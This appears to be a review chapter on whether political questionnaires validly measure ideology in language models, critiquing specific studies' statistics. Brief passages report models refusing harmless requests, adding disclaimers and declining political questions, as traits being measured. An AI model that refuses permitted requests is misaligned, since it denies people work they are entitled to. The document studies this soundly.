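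Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12 to 31 per cent of choices in the experiments without the added phrase, and 43 per cent in Brazil with it. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia designed the labelling experiment after seeing the first results and ran it on one model, so the size of the effect may not apply to other models. The experiment still shows that a left-right structure in simulated answers can depend on a few words that a researcher would probably not think worth reporting.

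A newer and larger commercial model seems to have some of the same problems. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), GPT-5.4 simulated 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, 30 times each, on eight questions about immigration and 19 about ethics. The average answers were moderately accurate, but the simulated opinions varied too little, and a map of which answers go together bore little resemblance to the human one. Splitting up the questionnaire, as is usual, is not the cause, because asking all the questions in one prompt worked at least as well as asking a few at a time.

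### What an invariance test on an ideology scale would need

Ma and Powell, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, and Lam and colleagues compare simulated and human answers, but none tests measurement invariance or uses an established ideology scale. Their results show whether a model reproduces the connections between opinions, but not whether an item has the same loading and intercept for models as for people. Without equal intercepts, a researcher can't say that a model is two points to the left of the average voter.

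Choosing a scale would be the first obstacle, because an invariance test starts from a structure that fits the human answers. The five-factor model of the MFQ-30 fitted poorly even in Sweden, and the PCT has no established human factor structure. A scale with a published confirmatory analysis, such as Demel's German one, would be a better choice.

The simulated respondents would also need profiles from the same people who answered the scale, detailed enough that they differ in more than a left-right label. If that label is the only political information in the prompt, the model can place every item on a single dimension, and the test will fail at the first step regardless of the model's own politics.

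## Agreement between tests and with behaviour on other tasks

A total score can be informative even if the items behind it don't form the expected factors. If it is, a model that scores as left-wing on one questionnaire should also do so on others, and its essays and advice should lean the same way. Researchers have compared several political quizzes with one another. Most studies that compared scores with behaviour used scales of prejudice, morality or conversational style, so their results apply to ideology only by analogy.

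### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations into one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. For example, a researcher could measure voters' economic and social conservatism using both a questionnaire and ratings by their friends.

| Correlation between | Technical name | Expected size |
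| --- | --- | --- |
| The same trait measured by different methods | Monotrait-heteromethod | High |
| Different traits measured by the same method | Heterotrait-monomethod | Lower |
| Different traits measured by different methods | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Lowest |

Suppose voters' questionnaire scores for economic conservatism correlate at 0.5 with their friends' ratings of it, but the questionnaire's economic and social scores correlate at 0.7. The economic score is then more closely related to the social score than to another measure of the same trait. The two traits may go together in these voters, or something about the questionnaire, such as acquiescence, may raise both scores. If the friends' ratings of the two traits also correlate at 0.7, the questionnaire probably isn't the cause.

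### Three political quizzes

Sakhawat and colleagues correlated language models' scores on the Political Compass Test (PCT), 8values and SapplyValues. The economic axes agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The PCT's social axis correlated at 0.72 with the progressive-conservative axis of SapplyValues, but at only 0.03 with its authority axis. They conclude that, for language models, the PCT's social axis reflects cultural values more than attitudes to authority.

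The matrix also shows a correlation of 0.74 between the PCT's social axis and the authority axis of 8values, which the paper's text doesn't discuss. This is slightly higher than the social axis's correlation with progressivism. The authority axes of 8values and SapplyValues are only weakly correlated (−0.19), so the unusual axis may be SapplyValues' authority axis rather than the PCT's social axis.

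### Seventy rows from seven models

The study's main phase covers 26 models, but the p-values in the correlation matrix are too small to come from 26 independent models. A correlation of 0.921 among 26 models would have a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, while the paper reports 4.6 × 10⁻²⁸. With 70 observations and the paper's correction for multiple tests, applied to all 28 correlations in the matrix, the p-value would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁸. The prompt experiment also has 70 rows, because seven models answered under ten prompts each.

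One model's repeated answers aren't independent, so the real sample size is closer to seven, the number of models. At that size, the 95 per cent intervals are about 0.55 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92, −0.07 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.72, and −0.74 to 0.77 for the correlation of 0.03.

Another inconsistency supports the same explanation. The paper describes the 0.72 as the "aligned" version of a raw correlation of −0.64, but reversing an axis changes only the sign of a correlation, so −0.64 would become 0.64. The −0.64 comes from the averages of the 26 models, so the two figures seem to come from different sets of models.

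Sakhawat and colleagues report only the 0.05 and the 0.64 in the right-hand column. The other correlations can be calculated from the average scores of all 26 models in the appendix. A positive value means that left-wing, libertarian and progressive scores go together.

| Axes | Seven models, ten prompts each | Averages of 26 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCT economic, 8values economic | 0.92 | 0.71 |
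| PCT economic, SapplyValues economic | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 8values economic, SapplyValues economic | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| PCT social, 8values authority | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| PCT social, SapplyValues authority | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| PCT social, SapplyValues progressive | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| PCT economic, PCT social | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 8values authority, 8values progressive | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The economic axes agree much less across the 26 models. In the smaller set, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 3.0 on the PCT's economic axis, and the next-highest score was −2.5. An outlier like this can produce a high correlation by itself, as GPT-3.5 did in the French PCT results. Grok 4 is also an outlier in the larger set. Without it, the three economic correlations fall to 0.60, 0.37 and 0.38.

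Including Grok 4 also makes the PCT's two axes look more independent than they are for the other models. The correlation between them is 0.65 across all 26 models and 0.84 without Grok 4. Both figures are higher than the correlation between the economic axes of the PCT and SapplyValues, so the PCT fails the matrix's test of discriminant validity on these models. The cause could be a real link between the PCT's two axes, as there is among Americans, or a general response to anything that sounds left-wing.

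### What "libertarian" means on the PCT

Twenty of the 26 models score on the libertarian side of the PCT but on the authoritarian side of SapplyValues. In total, 25 models score as libertarian on the PCT, and 21 score as authoritarian on SapplyValues, by at most 2.2 points.

The items make this less surprising. The SapplyValues authority axis is largely about whether society needs a strong state, with items such as "society requires structure and bureaucracy in order to function". The PCT's social axis includes many propositions about sex, religion, punishment and raising children. Someone who supports gay adoption, opposes the death penalty and wants well-staffed regulators would score as libertarian on the PCT and somewhat authoritarian on SapplyValues. A low social score on the PCT is poor evidence that someone wants a small state, which is what "libertarian" implies in American usage,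 so "socially liberal" is a safer description.

The data do not show that the PCT's social axis measures cultural progressivism rather than attitudes to authority. The social axis correlates at 0.82 with the 8values authority axis, which has items on surveillance and on law and order. But the authority and progressive axes of 8values correlate at 0.86 with each other, so 8values hardly distinguishes the two traits across these models.

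Sakhawat and colleagues also compared two base models from Meta's Llama 3 family with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning made both models more progressive on SapplyValues, by 2.2 and 5.9 points. On the PCT's social axis, both moved towards the authoritarian end, by 3.3 and 1.6 points, although they should have become more libertarian if that axis tracked progressivism. Their 8values scores also moved towards authority. Two models are little evidence, and the base models may not have been responding to the content of the questions. Their social scores on the PCT were −4.6 and −4.3, close to the −4.4 that a respondent would get by strongly disagreeing with everything.

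### Many tests that agree on the direction

The best evidence that the tests agree comes from David Rozado's *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024). He gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. The tests have different authors and set their centres in different ways, so a fault in one test can't explain the overall result. If each test placed a model on the left or right at random, all 11 would agree about once in a thousand times.

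That calculation assumes that the tests make independent errors, which is unlikely when they share items. "All authority should be questioned" appears word for word in both the PCT and 8values, which also share a nearly identical sentence about freer markets making freer people. The PCT and SapplyValues both ask whether land should be a commodity, and all three quizzes ask whether charity is better than state welfare. If a model answers a shared statement the same way in two quizzes, that shows reliability, but it isn't independent evidence that both quizzes measure ideology.

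The tests also share a format. The three quizzes that Sakhawat and colleagues compared all consist of agree-disagree statements, and the models answered them under the same instructions with the same letter codes. Campbell and Fiske wanted methods that differed as much as possible, such as questionnaires and observers' ratings, so that errors specific to one method would not appear in the other. If a model tends to pick the more respectable answer, or if a guardrail makes it reject harsh statements, every quiz will show the same lean.

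Two tests that both place models on the left may still rank them differently. If every model scores between −3 and −5 on both tests, the model furthest left on one could be the most moderate on the other. Rozado's result therefore supports the claim that conversational models generally choose left-of-centre answers on political questionnaires. It gives less support to rankings of models, which require models' scores to correlate across tests.

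### Sexism, racism and moral foundations

Jung and colleagues tested whether scores on the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) correlate as theory predicts. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory measures hostile sexism, such as the belief that women seek power over men, and benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale includes an item on whether Black Americans would be as well off as white Americans if they tried harder.

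The table gives the correlations that Jung and colleagues report for 17 models. The intervals are approximate and treat the models as independent.

| Scales | Expected from studies of people | Correlation across models | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racism and sexism | Moderate, positive | 0.47 | −0.01 to 0.78 |
| MFQ authority and benevolent sexism | Weak to moderate, positive | 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.75 |
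| MFQ fairness and hostile sexism | Weak, negative | −0.37 | −0.72 to 0.13 |

All three correlations have the expected sign and roughly the expected size, but their intervals all include zero. With the preprint's 13 models, a correlation of 0.43 would have an interval from about −0.16 to 0.79. The models also come from only a few families, so the intervals understate the uncertainty.

The racism and sexism scales could correlate even if neither measures prejudice, because models that are better at recognising the respectable answer will score low on both. Plisiecki and colleagues found a tendency of this kind across a much larger set of questionnaires. Comparing scores with behaviour on ordinary tasks can help distinguish between the explanations, because the respectable choice is less obvious in those tasks than on a prejudice scale.

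### Letters, neighbourhoods and advice

For each scale, Jung and colleagues chose a task in which the same attitude might affect what a model writes. They left out Centaur, the model trained on psychological experiments, because it didn't follow the instructions well enough, which left 16 models.

One study measured sexism by asking language models for 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. It then counted words associated with male stereotypes, such as "confident" and "brilliant", and with female ones, such as "warm" and "diligent". A score above 1 meant that the letters followed the stereotypes, and the 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

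Models that scored as less sexist on the inventory tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the inventory but wrote the most stereotyped letters.

However, the word count is flawed because its list of communal words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". It counts the pronoun in "her work" but not in "his work". Two letters that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns would therefore score as sexist, and some of the difference between models could come from how often they use possessives. This weakens the evidence about sexism but doesn't affect the other tasks.

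For racism, the prompt came from someone who was moving to a large American city and described themselves as white or Black. The model had to recommend five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. Each neighbourhood had an "opportunity index", which combines income, rents, unemployment and similar figures. The score was the difference between the average index of the neighbourhoods recommended to white users and the average for Black users.

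Here too the correlation with the questionnaire was negative, and model size is a likely reason. The gap between white and Black users was 0.86 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, then 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 as the models got larger, and Jung and colleagues report that larger models tend to score lower on the racism scale. A model can't steer people towards richer neighbourhoods unless it has information about which ones are richer. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, had a gap of just 0.01, which could reflect a lack of that information rather than fairness. If larger models have more information about American cities and can also better identify the socially acceptable answer to a questionnaire, size alone could produce the negative correlation.

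Comparing models of similar size would test this explanation, but it wouldn't make the scale more useful for choosing a model. A company that picked a model for its low racism score could easily end up with one that treats Black users worse.

For the MFQ, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice matched an action that supported a moral foundation or one that opposed it. Its judgements agreed with those of human annotators 88 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 answers. Across the five foundations, correlations between questionnaire scores and advice were negative or weakly positive.

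Some dilemmas are only loosely related to the questionnaire. In one, a family friend refuses to shower, and advising the user to confront her counts as support for purity. One of the MFQ's purity items is about whether chastity is an important virtue. A person could value chastity and still think it rude to mention someone's smell. If the task doesn't measure purity, a weak correlation between the two is little evidence about the questionnaire's validity.

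Giving people the same dilemmas would show whether their purity scores predict their advice. Jung and colleagues gave their 150 human participants only the questionnaires, to measure consistency. Their evidence on the link between attitudes and behaviour in people comes from earlier studies, which used other tasks.

### How well attitudes predict behaviour in people

People's answers can also be a poor guide to what they do. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, only one of which turned them away. When he later wrote to the same businesses, more than 90 per cent of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of studies and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30.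 Stephen Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies found an average correlation of 0.38.

How well an attitude question predicts behaviour depends largely on how closely it matches that behaviour. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about contraception and later recorded which of them had used the pill. Pill use correlated at 0.08 with general attitudes to birth control and at 0.57 with attitudes to using the pill in the next two years. A general sexism scale might therefore not predict the adjectives people use in reference letters very well.

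A person's behaviour on one occasion is a noisy measure, and averaging over many occasions raises its correlation with their attitudes. Such noise doesn't explain the models' results, because their scores are already averages over dozens or hundreds of responses and five full repetitions. But 16 models are too few to show that attitude scores predict behaviour less well in models than in people. A correlation of 0.38 among 16 models would have an interval from about −0.14 to 0.74. The negative correlations for sexism and racism are a stronger sign of a difference, since people's attitudes rarely predict the opposite behaviour.

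### Labelling the political bias of news

Sakhawat and colleagues compared models' political scores directly with their behaviour. Their 26 models rated 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right). On average, the ratings were 0.26 points to the left of the reference labels from Ground News, a website that combines the ratings of three organisations that monitor media bias.

The researchers then used regressions to check whether a model's questionnaire scores predicted its errors. A model's economic score on the PCT didn't predict the size of its errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.86), and its economic and societal scores on 8values didn't predict whether it rated centrist articles too far left or right. The relationship closest to significance was between a model's progressive score on SapplyValues and how much worse it did on far-right articles than on far-left ones (p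 = 0.066).

The paper describes these results as a "decoupling" of identity and performance, but 26 models are too few to show that there is no relationship. The true correlation would have to be about 0.53 for a study of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The p-value of 0.066 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.37, the same size as Kraus's average for people. That estimate is also unreliable, because the 26 models made only 78 predictions about far-left articles, which means the far-left side of the comparison uses just three articles.

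It's also unclear why ideology should affect this task. Each article is labelled according to the news outlet that published it, whatever the article is about. A model that recognises the outlet or its style can give the right label without any political view of its own, just as a socialist and a conservative can agree that a certain newspaper is right-wing. If models label articles this way, their errors would depend mostly on their knowledge of the outlets.

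Supporters of opposing political sides often each see the same news report as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If models did the same, left-leaning ones would rate articles as further right than other models do. Testing this would require individually labelled articles, with many more at the extremes. Until then, the null result is only slight evidence against the questionnaires, because it could have occurred even if they were valid measures of ideology.

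### Abstract values and concrete cases

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (José Luiz Nunes and colleagues, 2024) compares models' answers on the MFQ with their judgments of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenes in which someone breaks a norm. A model that rates loyalty as highly relevant to right and wrong should also judge disloyal acts severely. The study has usable results for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

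Jung and colleagues describe the result of Nunes and colleagues' study as reasonable validity with low reliability. Nunes and colleagues, however, found that both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument, but that their abstract values conflicted with their judgements of concrete cases. They call this hypocrisy, which suggests an intention to deceive, but the study didn't test for one. A simpler possibility is that abstract statements and concrete scenes elicit different learned patterns of response.

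The study tested two models, too few to show whether the instruments rank models in the same order. The vignettes, as Jung and colleagues point out, are another closed questionnaire with a rating scale, so the study compares two kinds of stated judgement. A conflict between them is still relevant to political scores, because many PCT propositions are general maxims, and a model that agrees with a maxim about punishment might not apply it when judging a particular burglar.

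### A questionnaire written for models

All these scales were written for people, so poor predictions could mean either that human constructs don't suit models or that models' self-reports don't match their behaviour. Contreras tried to separate these explanations by writing 300 items about things that models visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers or agreeing too readily with the user. He gave the items repeatedly to 25 models from 17 developers.

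A factor analysis of the 240 direct statements produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They were very reliable, with alphas of at least 0.93, and appeared again in the other half of the runs. However, the fit in confirmatory analysis was poor.

To measure behaviour, he wrote 20 ordinary requests that gave the models a chance to show these tendencies, and collected five replies to each from every model. Three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

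| Factor | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and judge models | People's ratings and judge models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were hardly related to what people observed. The interval for the average correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings runs from −0.07 to 0.18, so a moderate average relationship is unlikely. Unreliable ratings limit the highest observable correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor, but they don't explain the result, because the correlations remain low after correction for every factor except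 verbosity.

Self-report's failure on guardedness is the most informative because people's ratings of that trait were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Even for verbosity, the most successful factor, self-report correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies, a measure that doesn't depend on human or model raters.

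Future validation studies that use only judge models may overstate how well a questionnaire works. For responsiveness, self-report had a correlation of 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was significant in a single test (p = 0.04) without correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs replication.

Contreras concludes that the gap is a property of self-report in language models, not of human vocabulary. The result does make it hard to attribute the gap to human constructs alone. But he kept the usual five-point agreement scale, so his main comparison can't separate the effect of self-description from that of the answer format. His own scenario items, which offered four possible actions instead, suggest that the format matters a great deal. Models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on direct statements about the same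 tendencies (an average correlation of −0.07). In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, that would be a failure of convergence between the two types of item, even without behavioural data.

How far this applies to ideology depends on the wording of the items. To respond to a statement such as "I tend to add disclaimers", a model has to describe its own conduct, and it could get that wrong if it lacks accurate information about how it usually replies. Most PCT propositions are opinions about the world, so responding to them doesn't require this self-knowledge. The prejudice scales also consist largely of such opinions and still failed to predict behaviour, though the letters and housing tasks matched their content only loosely. A closer test for ideology, following Davidson and Jaccard's example, would be to ask a model whether it supports rent control, then check which side its advice to a city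 council favours.

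## Estimating political position without self-report scales

If a language model has a position on a left-right dimension, researchers should be able to detect it without asking the model to agree or disagree with statements. Political scientists estimate politicians' positions from their votes and newspapers' positions from their wording. Researchers can also examine a language model's internal states. Each method makes its own assumptions, and several still depend on the model's answers to direct questions.

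### How votes give positions

An ideal point is an actor's position on a dimension, estimated from its choices. O'Hagan and Schein (2023) describe the original method in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal gave every legislator and every bill a position in the same space, and let the distance between the two determine how likely the legislator was to vote for the bill. A common one-dimensional version is:

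P(yea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼ(xᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here xᵢ is the ideal point of legislator i, βⱼ is the point where bill j divides opponents from supporters, and αⱼ is how sharply it divides them. If a conservative bill has β = 0 and α = 4, a member at −0.5 has a 12 per cent chance of voting for it, and a member at 0.5 has an 88 per cent chance. The software searches for the values of x, α and β that make the recorded votes most likely. It uses only the votes, so researchers have to decide afterwards what the dimension means.

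The ideal-point model is very similar to the one-factor model of a questionnaire, with α as the loading. Adding language models to the table of votes therefore raises the problem of measurement invariance again. A model's ideal point is comparable to a senator's only if each bill separates yes votes from no votes at the same point on the scale, and equally sharply, in both groups.

### Models among legislators, justices and voters

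In the revised version of their 2025 paper, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 43 models with three groups of Americans. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, and to choose from two or three short options. Each comparison leaves out a few models.

| Comparison group | Choices | Where the models fall |
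| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | Spread across the gap between the parties, left of the typical Republican |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | All left of the moderate conservatives Roberts and Kennedy, a few beyond the most liberal justice |
| 60,000 voters | 46 policy questions from a 2022 election survey | All on the Democratic side, several beyond the average strong Democrat |

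The same models therefore look moderate next to legislators and strongly liberal next to voters. The order of the models also changes a great deal between the two comparisons. A difference between the groups' centres could make the models look more liberal next to voters, but it would not change their order. GLM 5 Turbo is one of the most conservative models among the legislators and one of the four most liberal among the voters. Phi 3.5 MoE moves the other way, from one of the most liberal to one of the three most conservative.

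One likely reason is that it's often hard to tell from a bill's title which party supports it, while a survey question about abortion or gun control is easy to place. Another is that some models respond to the format. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, is at the liberal extreme when placed among either legislators or justices, but it's also the only model whose answers changed a lot when Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the options.

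A model's "Yay" is a one-word answer to a hypothetical question rather than a vote, and the comparison with voters also relies on a questionnaire. Aldahoul and colleagues accept that their estimates describe a model in an assigned role. They also tested other wordings of the voter prompt on the 33 models that took a stance on at least half of the items every time. Agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If a model supports half of the proposals, a kappa of 0.7 means that about one answer in seven changed.

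### What the inconsistency score measures

A model's average position could hide strong opinions on both sides. To check for this, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each of the 46 survey answers as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, and calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The variance was about 0.79 for the median voter, and averaged 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.60 for the models. By these figures, the models are as consistent as strong partisans, although the paper's introduction says that most are close to the median voter in this respect.

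Because each answer has only two possible values, the variance depends only on the share p of answers that are conservative, and equals 4p(1 − p). A score of 0.79 means that about 27 per cent of the answers, or roughly 12 of 46, go against the respondent's usual side. A score of 0.60 means that about 18 per cent do, or roughly 8 of 46.

The score is therefore another measure of how one-sided a respondent is. It doesn't measure whether the exceptions make sense together. A model whose only conservative answers are eight on policing gets the same score as one that gives eight conservative answers at random.

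The same arithmetic applies to a result about post-training. In three model families, the base models scored near the centre of the voter scale in most cases, and the instruction-tuned versions scored close to strong Democrats. The variance also fell, as it must when answers move from an even mix to mostly liberal ones. Aldahoul and colleagues interpret this fall as a sign that tuning seems to make a model's ideology more coherent, but it is not separate evidence from the shift in scores. A base model can also score near the centre because it responds to something other than the content of the items. The researchers excluded a fourth family because its base model chose the first option on every item.

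Results for separate issues are more informative. For example, Mistral Large is liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent are more conservative than the average strong Republican's. On these survey questions, most models aren't moderate and few of their positions offset each other. This doesn't fit well with the paper's summary, which attributes the models' apparent moderation to strong positions that offset each other.

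### Why one dimension can fit so well

American legislators are highly polarised, so a single dimension that separates the parties predicts most of their votes. Aldahoul and colleagues applied their variance score to how often members of Congress vote with their own party's majority. The median was 0.19, which means that a typical member breaks with the party on about 5 per cent of votes.

That fit is almost no evidence about the models. They made up about 3 per cent of the voters in the analysis of Congress (42 models) and less than 0.1 per cent of the respondents in the survey analysis, so the dimension would be practically the same without them. Even a model that chose at random would get an ideal point, probably near the middle, and so look like a moderate.

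Aldahoul and colleagues scored the models by whether they sided with the Republican or the Democratic majority. The median variance was 0.66 on bills, which corresponds to siding with one party 79 per cent of the time, and 0.99 on court cases, which corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. The researchers describe the models as split about evenly between the parties on both, but that description fits only the court cases.

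A researcher could tell a centrist model from one that votes at random by checking how many of the model's votes its ideal point predicts. A centrist legislator supports some bills and opposes others in a predictable pattern, depending on where each bill divides the chamber. If a model's ideal point predicts its votes no better than chance, the model has no position on the dimension, even though the method assigns it a score.

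### The same models in ordinary conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues also sent five newer models the user's question from each of 1,019 real political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three other models classified each response as liberal, conservative or neutral. All three produced valid classifications for 883 of the conversations.

Most responses were neutral, from 64 per cent for Mistral Large 3 to 81 per cent for the original replies. Among the rest, liberal responses were more common than conservative ones for every model. The difference was 23.5 percentage points for Mistral Large 3, 14.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 6.3 for the original replies. The responses therefore lean the same way as the survey answers, but less strongly. A model that answers like a strong Democrat when it has to choose between "Support" and "Oppose" usually responds neutrally to a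 user's ordinary question.

The judges agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.38). They came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which all had models in the comparison, so the panel is less independent than the paper claims. The paper describes the judges as coming from companies that had no models in the comparison.

An experiment in the same paper tested whether the estimated positions predict a model's influence on people. Aldahoul and colleagues picked the models that scored most conservative and most liberal on each of four issues, and had 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals with them. When the researchers didn't tell the models which side to argue, people's opinions did not move detectably towards the models' measured positions (−0.2 percentage points). Opinions did move when the researchers assigned the models a side. The first result is weak evidence against the estimates,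 because three minutes of mostly neutral conversation might not change anyone's mind, whatever the model's leanings.

### A measure built from survey research

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) still presented models with statements, but changed the statements and how the models responded. They took items on political leaning from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, and compared them with the Political Compass Test (PCT). Unlike the PCT's website, the survey programmes document how they developed and tested their items. The PCT also has loaded propositions and some with no obvious political content, such as one on astrology.

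For each statement, GPT-4 wrote a reworded version and one expressing the opposite political view. Eleven models responded to all three versions with ten different introductions, mostly in their own words. A separate classifier then labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. Faulborn and colleagues discarded the third of the data where the classifier was least certain. They scored the rest with the same formula for both instruments:

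Bias = (B_right − B_left) / 2

B_right is the share of right-wing statements that a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and B_left is the same for left-wing statements. The bias is (B_right − B_left)/2, which ranges from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If B_left is 0.5 and B_right is −0.3, the bias is −0.4. As on any balanced scale, a model that agrees with everything scores zero, and so does one that always writes neutral responses.

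No model scored clearly right-wing on either instrument. The base models scored close to zero, and most instruction-tuned models scored on the left, though none was extreme. The PCT exaggerated the left-wing lean of GPT-3.5 on both dimensions, and of some smaller models on cultural issues. Both instruments were scored with the same rule, so these differences come from the items and not from the hidden weights on the PCT's website.

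Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two instruments rank the models, was 0.60 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. Of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven models, the instruments ranked 11 in opposite order on cultural issues and 8 on economic ones.

Even this agreement may come mostly from the difference between the four base models and the seven instruction-tuned ones. If both instruments placed every tuned model to the left of every base model but ranked the models within each group at random, tau would average 0.51. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that post-training moves models to the left than it is for any ranking of the tuned models.

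The choice of statements can change a model's apparent political position. GPT-3.5 agreed with a PCT proposition that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect support from society, which counts as right-wing, and with a survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the difference to framing. A tendency to agree would produce the same answers, and many voters would accept both statements without contradicting themselves.

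The survey items have a far better record with people than the PCT, but this doesn't establish invariance between people and models. Two of the paper's authors decided which answers count as left-wing or right-wing, with good but imperfect agreement (a kappa of 0.77). The introductions still affected the results, especially for base models. Llama 2 7B leaned left when the prompt asked for an opinion and right when it asked for a response.

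### Counting refusals separately

Most questionnaires force a model to take a side. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) let models decline to answer and treated declining as a behaviour to measure. They wrote 105 prompts on economic and social issues in American politics, collected free-text responses, and used another model to sort the responses into four levels of agreement plus "prefer not to answer".

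Their analysis uses item response theory, a family of models that includes the equation for ideal points. It has two stages:

1. The first stage estimates how likely a model is to decline each item. It has the same form as the equation for a vote, with "declines" in place of "votes yea".
2. The second stage uses only the items that the model answered. It estimates a left-right position from the level of agreement and allows the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" to differ between items.

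The paper's equations have 1 − exp in the denominator where the standard formula has 1 + exp. This must be a misprint, since the printed version can give negative probabilities.

Suppose a model declines 90 prompts and gives left-wing answers to the other 15. A forced-choice test would make it answer all 105 and might indicate a strong ideology. The two-stage analysis would show that the model usually declines to answer and leans left when it does answer. Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard models often avoid political questions rather than take a side.

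To give the scale known reference points, they trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and included the unmodified versions. This resembles the old method of checking an attitude scale on groups that ought to differ. However, the training data and the test items are based on the same psychological account of American ideology, so a high score may show only that a model responds like one trained on that account.

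The effective sample is also smaller than 630 responses per prompt, because those responses are 105 repeats from each of six models, and the researchers trained four of the models to differ.

The first stage also assumes that avoidance and political bias depend on the same underlying attribute. But a company can train a model to decline political questions whatever the model's leanings, and refusals are then evidence of company policy. Refusals also create a selection problem in the second stage. If a model declines exactly the questions it would have given right-wing answers to, its remaining answers make it look further left than it is.

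### Dimensions from descriptions of politicians

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 public figures, without choosing a political dimension in advance. They prompted each model in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported, using only "Tell me about" and the person's name. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable the description was, from "very negative" to "very positive".

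Buyl and colleagues tagged the figures by the causes each figure supported or opposed, using 61 tags adapted from the Manifesto Project's categories. For each combination of model and language, they averaged the ratings of the figures with each tag, then ran a principal component analysis on these averages.

The first component explained 54.7 per cent of the variance. Combinations that favoured figures associated with pluralism and progressive causes were at one end, and those that favoured conservative nationalists were at the other. The second component explained 11.3 per cent and ran from criticism of China to support for free markets and a world with several great powers.

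The method partly accounts for the size of the first component, because one person can have several tags. If many people have both the "equality" and "minority groups" tags, the averages for those tags will rise and fall together in any model's ratings. The researchers also named the components after seeing the results, as in any analysis of this kind.

Neither component is the economic left-right axis of an ideology scale. This is partly because the models come from many countries and were prompted in languages including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, so their descriptions of foreign leaders and dissidents differ far more than their views on tax would. Prompt language also had a clear effect, and responses to English, French and Spanish prompts were on the progressive side. A model's position on these dimensions therefore depends partly on the prompt language, as it does on the PCT.

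Asking a model for a description is much closer to normal use than asking for its opinion. But the model that writes each description also rates it. If a model applies a strict standard for "positive", or uses the word differently in Russian and English, its descriptions will seem to differ politically even when human readers would see no difference. A panel of readers could test this by rating the same descriptions in each language.

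### Reading politics from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a regression that predicts something about the text, such as its author's party, from these numbers. If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

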